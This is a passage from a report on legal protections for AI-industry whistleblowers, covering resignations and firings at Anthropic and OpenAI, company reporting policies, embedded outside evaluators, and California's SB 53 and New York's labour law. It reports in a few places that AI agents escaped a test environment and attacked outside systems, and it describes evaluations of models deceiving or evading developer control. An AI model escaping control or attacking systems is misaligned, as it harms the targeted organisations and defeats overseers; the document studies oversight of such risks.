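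The companies could answer that Kim predicted violations rather than reporting any that had occurred. He would have a stronger argument under the EU Directive, which expressly covers breaches that are very likely to happen. His wrongful discharge claim is a version of the one George Geary lost, so he would do best to point to a policy the legislature has already declared. The federal fraud laws offered him little protection, because neither company's shares were publicly traded when Ba dismissed him and the complaints he describes were internal.

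Kim's lawsuit could show whether an AI engineer can use ordinary employment law to challenge a dismissal over safety. But a settlement would leave that question unanswered, and a court might decide the case entirely on why Ba dismissed him.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on the first and largest stage of training models. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that could improve itself. More than 100 million people saw the posts overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

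According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon argued that both companies' safety work is inadequate given the pressure they are under. He did not accuse either company of faking that work. In his account, their researchers see the hazards but continue because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and he thinks private companies should not make such a decision alone.

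Anthropic did not immediately comment. However, Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (AI far more capable than people).

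Several news outlets called Coxon a whistleblower. He warned the public about a danger he had learned of through his work, but he did not reveal withheld evidence of risk. He told *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that it would, because companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners". His warning was a judgement about where the industry was heading, and other experts could assess it without access to Anthropic's files.

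Coxon's financial stake also differed from Kokotajlo's. He resigned from Anthropic after four months, and its equity starts to vest after six, so he lost his equity under the normal vesting schedule rather than as a punishment. He could have kept some of it by staying silent for another two months. In response to the suspicion that dire warnings are marketing, he told Mills that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. This is a reasonable answer for Anthropic but not for OpenAI, whose equity he still holds.

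Under OpenAI's old exit terms, Coxon could have lost all of that equity by calling the company irresponsible. He was able to speak because OpenAI had stopped using the clause after the press exposed it in 2024, not because of any new statute.

Coxon hardly needed a whistleblower law. He had already resigned, so neither company could dismiss him, and he revealed no secrets that they could sue over. A ban on non-disparagement clauses would protect a warning like his more directly than a ban on retaliation. The Silenced No More Act would not protect it, because he was not describing unlawful acts in a workplace. On 5 October he told the New York City Council that AI companies were "being extremely reckless given the stakes", according to Digital Journal's *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (2026).

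### Three researchers and an outside safety group

Some people still working at OpenAI also spoke openly that September. Mikita Balesni wrote on X that he worked there and thought AI had a more than 10 percent chance of killing all humans. Tomek Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Jasmine Wang warned that it was dangerous to rush towards AI that improves itself.

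About three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed all three. On 1 October it said its investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (2026). The matter involved an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The researchers did not comment at first. They later accused OpenAI of removing them because it put its corporate interests before safety, and on 9 October the company defended the dismissals as a response to a "breach of trust", according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

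When the dismissals became public, nobody outside OpenAI knew exactly what the three had shared or with whom. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. If so, the company had a legitimate reason for concern, because such details could help an attacker or a rival. But OpenAI was also facing criticism for disclosing safety incidents too slowly. In July its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak says he was the company's technical contact when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated that attack. Congressman Greg Casar wrote that OpenAI seemed to be firing whistleblowers, and promised to demand an explanation.

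The researchers probably had no legal protection, regardless of what they shared. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Nolan, said that California protects workers who disclose information to the government, to law enforcement or inside their company, but not to the press or other private parties. He knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organisations and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He added that this did not settle whether OpenAI was right to dismiss them, which he would not judge until more facts emerged.

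In 2024, the Right to Warn signatories listed "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise" among the recipients that companies should accept for employees' concerns about risk. Such groups often understand a test result better than a government office would, and they can respond quickly. But they lack a regulator's powers, and a company can't be sure they will keep its secrets unless they have signed a contract with it. As a compromise, a law could name particular organisations as recipients and require them to keep reports confidential. This would protect an employee who needs expert advice before deciding whether a result is alarming, without protecting disclosures to everyone who claims to work on safety.

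Whether an employee is legally protected can currently depend on who receives the evidence. In the same week as the dismissals, California's attorney general sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena about cybersecurity incidents and risks related to its models. An OpenAI employee who gave the attorney general evidence of a suspected violation would have had a claim against retaliation, but probably not if they had given the same evidence to a safety group.

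The employee who knows of the withheld test result would face the same choice. In variant B, they could report the company's false statement to the attorney general as suspected deception of customers. In variant A, they could not identify a violation as easily, so a report to the attorney general might not qualify for protection under California's general whistleblower law either. They could still resign and say, as Coxon did, that the company was taking reckless risks. That would be fairly safe if they had not signed a non-disparagement clause, but the public would not learn that the test result exists.

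## Company reporting policies, outside evaluators and support for insiders

An employee with a worrying test result can usually report it to someone inside the company without breaking an NDA. AI developers encourage this, and California now requires the largest of them to run an anonymous internal channel. Staff can also get advice from outside support groups, and since autumn 2026 two companies have agreed to let independent evaluators work inside them. None of these arrangements gives an employee a legal right to make evidence public.

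### Whether staff should report internally first

Reporting internally first can be the fastest way to correct a problem. The people who ran a test can check a colleague's concern against the data the same day, and the company can delay a release without waiting for an official to obtain the record. An internal report also keeps dangerous details away from outsiders, and it lets an employee who has misread a result find out with little harm done. According to George Geary, US Steel withdrew its pipe casing after he took his objections to a vice-president.

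US Steel also dismissed him. The people who receive an internal report may be the ones who wanted the release. They can suppress the report by doing nothing or by giving it to lawyers who mark it as privileged. Most employees in the False Claims Act lawsuits that Dey and colleagues studied said their company had ignored them. Reporting internally also exposes the employee, and a manager can cut off access to the files before the employee has shown them to anyone else.

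Whether an employee should report internally first depends on why the evidence is missing from public view. Telling the managers responsible for a release is the obvious first step if they haven't seen a test result, but if they have seen it and decided to leave it out, an internal report mainly shows them who objects. Employees often can't tell which has happened. A law requiring them to report internally first would therefore do the most damage when the company is hiding something, while a law that lets them choose would still allow a quick internal fix.

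AIWI argues that strong government reporting channels also improve internal ones. This is plausible, because a company that wants to hear about a problem before the regulator does has to convince its staff that internal reporting is safe.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026 warned that the dismissals could have a "chilling" effect on other employees (Dent, 2026, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). Even if OpenAI had good reason to dismiss them, colleagues who don't know what the three did may avoid conversations that the rules allow. A clear written policy would reduce that uncertainty.

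### What the companies promise

In 2025 AIWI began a campaign asking AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. At the time, OpenAI was the only large developer that had published its full policy, which it did after the scandal over its exit agreements. Other companies had made shorter commitments in their codes of conduct or safety frameworks, the documents that describe how they manage catastrophic risks.

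| Company | Public document | How staff can report | Protection promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Raising Concerns Policy (2024) | Internally, or anonymously through a hotline | No retaliation |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy (October 2024 version) | Anonymously to the executive in charge of the policy | No retaliation |
| Google, including Google DeepMind | Code of Conduct | To the compliance team, or anonymously through a helpline | No retaliation |
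| Meta | Code of Conduct | Internally, or through a hotline | No retaliation |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework (2025) | Through its general reporting channels, anonymously if they wish | No retaliation |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | To government agencies, about imminent threats to public safety | "Whistleblower protections" |

Companies revise these documents often, so an employee should check the current version before relying on one.

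The promises cover different subjects. Anthropic's and Microsoft's commitments extend to concerns about how the company applies its own safety framework, whether or not anyone has broken a law. That would help in variant A of the invented case, where the company has broken no disclosure rule but may have ignored its own policy. A general code of conduct is most useful to someone who can point to a breach of law or company rules. xAI's commitment covers reports to the government, but only if there is an imminent threat. Most companies' internal policies treat reporting to the government as a separate right.

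In a reporting policy, who investigates a complaint matters as much as who may make one. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, staff were to report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior executive who oversaw the policy, and the company promised a way to take complaints about that officer to board members. The officer also had to update the board on serious cases. This is better than leaving a manager to judge a complaint about their own decision, but a concern about a release that the whole leadership supports would still go first to one of the leaders.

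OpenAI dropped non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers in May 2024. Anthropic's policy promised that no such clause would stop anyone from publicly raising safety concerns about the company or disclosing that the clause exists. Meta, by contrast, took a former employee, Sarah Wynn-Williams, to arbitration over a non-disparagement clause she had signed.

All of these are promises by an employer about its own conduct. The person who decides whether a company has broken its ban on retaliation may also work for the company, and a dismissed employee would usually need to rely on a statute to win in court.

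### How outsiders have rated the companies

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, published in July 2025, graded seven companies on 33 indicators in six areas. A panel of independent experts set the grades after reviewing public documents and companies' survey answers. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−, while Meta and xAI each received a D. The index did not include Microsoft. It covered whistleblowing only as part of governance, one of the six areas, so a company's overall grade is weak evidence of how it treats someone who reports a problem.

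The December 2025 study *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* examined the frameworks of twelve companies more closely. Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They recorded a quotation and a reason for each score. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

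The governance scores matter most for internal reports because they cover who can challenge a decision. The median governance score was 20 percent. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, meaning their frameworks gave no role to staff who check the company's work independently of the people doing it. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. An employee at such a company might have nobody to tell except the managers responsible for the product.

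SaferAI's study measured only what the companies had written down, and a company may handle concerns better or worse than its framework suggests. The researchers also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear explanation, so employees can't rely much on promises that a company can quietly change.

Surveys of staff could show whether the policies work, but few exist. In AIWI's 2025 survey of people at leading AI companies, one respondent said it would be "extremely valuable" to have a dedicated channel where they could be certain that sharing information was authorised. Another thought such a channel would make whistleblowing routine. AIWI campaigns for these channels and selected the two anonymous comments, so they don't show how common the view is, but they are consistent with the evidence that uncertainty keeps people quiet.

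### Help for someone who is deciding whether to speak

Talking to a lawyer is usually the safest first step. A lawyer can work out which law applies before the employee does something that forfeits that law's protection, such as telling a manager about a securities fraud before writing to the SEC. The conversation is confidential, and the trade-secret immunity may cover it. AIWI connects AI staff with lawyers who work for free, and the staff can stay anonymous while AIWI finds them a lawyer. Whistleblower Aid, which represented Frances Haugen, offers similar help.

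An engineer may also see a strange result without knowing whether it is dangerous, and a lawyer can't answer that question. AIWI runs Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions. It is designed for questions that don't reveal confidential information, which limits how precise the answers can be. An engineer could ask how much help with a pathogen should count as alarming, but couldn't safely send the test record. AIWI suggests that insiders can also use the EU AI Office's channel to find out whether a concern is serious.

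Evidence may disappear while an employee is deciding whether to go public. Psst, a nonprofit that supports technology workers, offers an encrypted "digital safe" where people can leave information before they decide. Its lawyers look for connections between what different people have deposited. This could help when a company has split the evidence between employees, and could make each of them harder to single out. However, copying a company's files into the safe may breach an NDA, so the employee needs legal advice before depositing anything more than their own account of events.

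Money becomes the main problem once a company retaliates, as Tyler Shultz's parents found when they had to pay for his defence against Theranos. Defence funds and free lawyers can cover some of the legal costs, but no charity is likely to replace an engineer's lost equity. The Signals Network, a nonprofit, also offers whistleblowers psychological support and temporary safe housing.

These groups can make a disclosure safer and better prepared, but they can't forbid a company from retaliating, order it to hand over a document or stop it from selling a dangerous model.

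### Evaluators who work inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside expert who works inside a company for weeks or months, with access to systems that outsiders normally can't see. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving such evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to check its safety practices and report incidents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

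Anthropic began first. It explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would therefore examine the evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six employees of METR, the nonprofit evaluator, now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and roughly the same access as its own risk teams. Anthropic compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture.

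OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* supports that argument, since it states that the access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

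The terms differ a good deal:

| Evaluator | People and time | What it can examine | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Internal systems and tools, much as Anthropic's risk teams can | Anthropic can require redactions in set categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models covertly act against their developers, in training, tests and internal use | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information; extra limits on what staff say |
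| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour, on a handful of models | OpenAI can ask for redactions; no results about models used only internally |

METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

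### What evaluators can tell the public

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it decides whether information falls into a category it may redact. METR can reveal that Anthropic has redacted information and whether METR's findings depended on it.

The first major report under such terms, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on 5 November and examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3.

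Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It said the redactions targeted information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions freely and listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they hid.

This is better than outsiders not knowing the evidence exists, because a legislator who reads METR's report can ask Anthropic for the missing data. But readers still have to trust METR's interpretation, and METR says much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

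Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this is a poor basis for safety standards. Researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute. When experts have to rely so heavily on judgement, other experts need to see the same evidence. Her argument applies less to a clear test result, such as the one in the invented case, which a competent evaluator could confirm fairly easily.

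Transluce's terms include one safeguard that could matter to a whistleblower. OpenAI must let Transluce give an unredacted version of its findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. It could therefore report a finding that managers want to bury to people above them, even if the public never saw it. The same agreement excludes results about models used only inside OpenAI from the published report, although such models may be the company's most capable.

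### Whether evaluators are independent enough

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too small and has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't withdraw. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

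METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November report apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. This removes one conflict of interest, but another remains because evaluators need the company's permission to come back. For METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several companies, each company approved which of its private information METR could publish. METR admitted that its reliance on good relations with the companies had influenced the process.

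The comparison with bank examiners therefore overstates METR's authority. Bank examiners work for a government agency that can demand records and punish a bank, while METR is there by invitation. Anthropic has said that by 15 December 2026 it will propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. Such support could narrow the difference.

Companies also have reason to be cautious about outside evaluators. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* cites a study that found 247 security incidents caused by outside contractors and suppliers at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. A company can reduce this risk by recording which files an evaluator opens. But these records could endanger a source, because an evaluator who suddenly asks for one obscure test has probably heard about it from someone.

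### Whether staff can bring them concerns

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* points out that employees sometimes tell outside reviewers about problems they have kept from senior management. Embedded evaluators are attractive people to take a concern to because they talk to employees, have the expertise to judge the concern, and may already have permission to see the relevant files.

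However, their agreements restrict what they can publish from conversations with employees. Apollo Research, quoted by Mowshowitz, says it can't publish information based on discussions with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule guards against rumour, but Apollo may have to tell OpenAI what an employee said in order to publish it. In a small team, that could identify the employee.

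American law probably gives an employee who talks to an evaluator no more help than it gave the three OpenAI researchers. A court might not treat the conversation as a protected internal report, because even an evaluator who works in the company's offices is an outsider with no power to correct a violation. An employee who answers questions in an authorised interview is probably safe in practice, but one who hands over files that the evaluator has no permission to see could face the accusation that OpenAI made against the three researchers.

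Companies could remove much of this risk by stating in writing that staff may tell embedded evaluators about any safety concern, and that evaluators will not reveal who told them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate concerns. OpenAI's pilots of six weeks and four months fall far short of this. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if its findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

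### How far evaluators could replace a whistleblower

Outside evaluators have a major advantage over whistleblowers because nobody has to risk a career for them to see the evidence. They can also examine many records together, while an employee may know of only one.

But outside evaluators can examine only what their agreement with the company allows. OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets any access beyond what was first agreed, although Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. None of the OpenAI pilots described above is mainly about biological weapons. Evaluators will often need an insider like Erika Cheung, whose report brought inspectors to Theranos, to tell them which test to ask for.

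If the company in the invented case had hosted a team on the terms METR had at Anthropic, the team might have found the withheld test result itself or heard about it from an employee in an interview. The company could justifiably have redacted the details of the test, but it could not have vetoed the conclusion that its model substantially helps people towards making a biological weapon, unless it could fit that conclusion into one of the agreed categories. Even then, the team could have told the public that something important was missing.

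Under Apollo's terms at OpenAI, the team would have had to confirm the employee's account from the records, and a test of biological risks might have been outside its remit. The contracted evaluator in the hypothetical case may have no such terms. An ordinary testing contract can forbid an evaluator to publish anything, including the fact that the company has removed a result.

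## State laws on AI whistleblowers: California and New York

California has two laws that protect people who warn about dangerous AI. One covers reports of lawbreaking in any industry. The other, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and also protects some staff at AI companies who report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. New York legislators dropped the whistleblower section from their AI law, but the state's general labour law already protects workers who report danger, including many contractors.

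### California's general law

*Section 1102.5* of the California Labor Code (2024) forbids employers to retaliate against an employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct it. The report can concern any federal or state statute, or any local, state or federal rule, and the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe it was broken. The section applies even if finding such breaches is part of the employee's job, which matters to people a company pays to test its models. It also protects employees whom the employer only suspects of reporting, and employees whose relatives have reported.

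An employee who wins can recover damages and legal fees, and the employer may have to pay the employee a penalty of up to $10,000. According to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), California's supreme court confirmed in 2022 that courts must use the Labor Code's own burden of proof in these cases. Aviation and nuclear workers rely on the same two-step test under federal law.

The section does not protect a report about a danger that breaks no law. It also leaves employers free to act against employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets, so an employee who hands over a complete test record takes a bigger risk than one who describes the result.

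### How SB 53 turns withheld evidence into a breach

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter AI bill in 2024 and then asked for the report by Bommasani and colleagues. SB 53 was meant to carry out that report's recommendations with a "very light-touch approach", according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

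California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A *large* frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including its affiliates. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), the only publicly known frontier developers in January 2026 were OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was large. There are probably more now, because companies have since trained bigger models.

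A large frontier developer must:

- publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and comply with it;
- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

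Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers.

These duties help whistleblowers because ignoring them violates a state statute, and section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports the violation. A software engineer outside the safety team who learns that a published report omits an alarming result can now report the omission. The Institute for Law & AI considers this expansion of what employees can report the law's major success.

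A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted versions for five years. It can therefore withhold the details of a dangerous test, but would find it much harder to justify omitting the result without saying so.

The duties have limits. A smaller frontier developer has to publish only basic facts about a model, such as its release date and intended uses. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, Ganz and Koch add that a company does not have to update its assessment if it discovers a new risk after release. They argue that the law therefore leaves too much responsibility to individual employees. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes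 the approach as trusting companies to manage their own risks while officials check their claims. Officials can check those claims more effectively if an insider tells them where to look.

### Reports of catastrophic danger

SB 53 also added section 1107.1 to the Labor Code. The section protects "covered employees", those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", even when the company has broken no law. Critical safety incidents include deaths after a developer loses control of a model, harm from theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and harm from a catastrophic risk. They also include a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

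The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. That means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

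- provide expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form, and from lawful activity by the federal government. A fall in share value does not count as property damage. The risk can come from any of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those below the computing threshold.

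Covered employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. They can also use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline, whose staff must keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The law does not protect disclosures to the press or to outside safety groups.

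A frontier developer may not make or enforce a contract, including an NDA or severance agreement, that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. The developer must also tell these employees about their rights, either with workplace notices or in writing every year.

Large frontier developers must run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must tell the employee every month how its investigation is going and what it has done. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in the report. These rules would make it harder for a manager to suppress a warning than most of the companies' voluntary policies do. But the law requires only that the channel be "reasonable", and the Institute for Law & AI warns that employees might avoid one run by the company's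 own lawyers.

A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue, under the same two-step burden of proof, and can ask for a temporary order before the case is decided. The court needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the section, and must consider whether retaliation would frighten other staff into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order. Such an order is easier to obtain than interim relief in Britain, where the claim must look very likely to succeed. An order that restored an engineer's job could also let their equity continue to vest, which would prevent the largest loss most whistleblowers at AI companies face.

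### Criticisms of SB 53

Critics object most to the threshold of 50 people. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) calls it arbitrary and difficult to prove. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would seem not to qualify, and a risk of hundreds of deaths in separate incidents might not either. A cyberattack directed by a person also doesn't count, however large. Ben Gantt, a law student at Harvard, gives the example of an employee who reveals that a model encourages emotional attachment and contributes to psychotic episodes. Such a model endangers public health but probably doesn't pose a catastrophic risk under the Act.

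A high threshold limits how often staff can give officials a company's secrets over an ordinary disagreement about a product. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe in the danger, not proof that 51 people would die. But tests usually measure what a model can do rather than how many people someone might kill with it, so the number can lead to arguments that neither side can settle. The threshold will probably cause little trouble for a warning about biological weapons and much more for a warning about a faulty medical chatbot.

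It is also unclear who counts as a covered employee. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a broad reading could include everyone who works on information security, because stolen model weights can cause a critical safety incident. A narrow reading might include only part of the safety team. Limiting coverage to people who work on these risks will probably lead to better-informed reports, since they can judge the risks best. But an engineer needs to know before reporting whether the law applies, and a company can influence the answer by how it divides responsibilities.

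Contractors lost their protection during drafting. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this among the changes made in response to the bill's opponents, along with dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments for narrowing eligibility. Ganz and Koch most regret the loss of protection for outside evaluators, who understand the models but don't depend on the company for their careers. An NDA can still forbid these evaluators from telling a regulator about a catastrophic risk.

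Companies might object that evaluators often work for several competitors, and that developers would show evaluators less if evaluators could report what they saw. This would be a serious problem if evaluators could publish freely, but a much smaller one if they could report only to the attorney general.

Some contractors may be protected anyway. Section 1102.5 covers certain businesses that use workers supplied by another firm. A contractor who works full-time for one company might also persuade a court that they are an employee. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* advises AI companies to check their contractors' practices too, because California defines employment broadly.

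The penalty for retaliation is another weakness. SB 53 kept the existing maximum of $10,000, which is at most 0.002 percent of a large frontier developer's revenue. An employee who reports only a danger might not receive even that, because section 1102.5 ties the penalty to breaches of that section. Luskin adds that SB 53 doesn't explicitly provide for back pay or compensatory and punitive damages, and that it permits arbitration agreements. Greenberg Traurig nevertheless expects covered employees to be able to claim damages, and the Institute for Law & AI accepts that such lawsuits could deter companies more than the fine does.

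Johnson and colleagues' research on workplace injuries suggests that punitive damages matter a great deal. California's version of the public-policy exception already lets employees sue over some dismissals without meeting SB 53's definitions. Luskin thinks the exception gives AI employees significant rights, but this may be optimistic, because the employee still has to identify a clear public policy. SB 53 could help by providing one, at least for catastrophic risks.

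The law also uses two belief standards. A covered employee may use the anonymous channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects them only if they have reasonable cause for that belief. As the Institute for Law & AI points out, an employee with a sincere but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly and have no claim if the company worked out who they were and dismissed them. SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid companies from trying to identify the source. Legislators could easily fix the mismatch between the standards by extending the ban on retaliation to anyone entitled to use the channel. This would carry little risk of damaging false reports, since the information stays inside the company.

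### Whether the attorney general can act

A protected report achieves little if the recipient has no power to respond. The Institute for Law & AI argued in early 2026 that California's attorney general had no clear mandate to intervene unless a company had broken the law, and that no federal authority had established jurisdiction over these risks. The attorney general can pass a report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or another state agency, but SB 53 does not require any of them to act on it.

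In a survey of insiders by AIWI, cited by Ganz and Koch, every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand and act on their concerns. People who answer AIWI's surveys may be unusually worried about the subject. Ganz and Koch add that the attorney general's office had announced it was hiring an AI expert.

In November 2026 the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). In the lawsuit he also calls OpenAI a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). A public nuisance is conduct that unreasonably interferes with the public's health, safety or comfort, even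 if it breaks no specific safety rule.

If the court accepts this argument, the attorney general will be able to act on some dangers that legislators have not addressed. But the lawsuit followed incidents in which OpenAI's models had already attacked other organisations' systems, and a case based on a test result that only predicts harm would be harder to make.

No whistleblower claim under SB 53 seems to have become public in the law's first eleven months. Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI concerns a dismissal in September 2025, before the law took effect. In November 2026 four nonprofits sued five AI developers over their models' unauthorised cyberattacks, but the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges unfair business practices, not retaliation.

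Employees may have used the law even though no claims are public, because their reports are exempt from California's public records law and internal reports stay with the company. From January 2027, the attorney general must give the governor and legislature an annual anonymized summary of the reports the office has reviewed. These summaries should provide the first evidence of how often AI staff report to the state.

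### New York's section 740

Section 740 of the New York Labor Law, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* (2022), covers every industry. It prohibits employers from retaliating against an employee who tells a supervisor or a public body about an activity that the employee reasonably believes breaks the law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It also protects employees who threaten to make such a report or refuse to take part in the activity.

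In *Quirk v. Emergency Housing Group* (2003), a New York appeal court held that, to be protected, the employee had to prove an actual breach of law that also created a danger. Under amendments that took effect on 26 January 2022, a reasonable belief in either a breach or a danger is enough. According to Epstein Becker Green's *New York Expands Whistleblower Protections for Employees*, the amendments also extended protection to former employees and independent contractors. Contractors qualify if they are individuals who work for the company's business and have no employees.

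The Institute for Law & AI notes that serious harm to even one person can be enough under Section 740, because the section has no minimum number of deaths. Section 740 is also clearer than SB 53 about who can receive a whistleblower's report. Its public bodies include courts, government agencies, and Congress and its members, while Luskin finds it unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a "federal authority" under the California law.

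The main drawback is that employees must usually tell a supervisor before going to a public body, and give the employer a reasonable chance to correct the problem. They can skip this step if:

- there is an imminent and serious danger to the public;
- they reasonably believe that someone would destroy evidence or conceal the problem;
- the activity could endanger a child;
- they reasonably believe that someone would be physically harmed;
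- they reasonably believe that the supervisor already knows and will not correct the problem.

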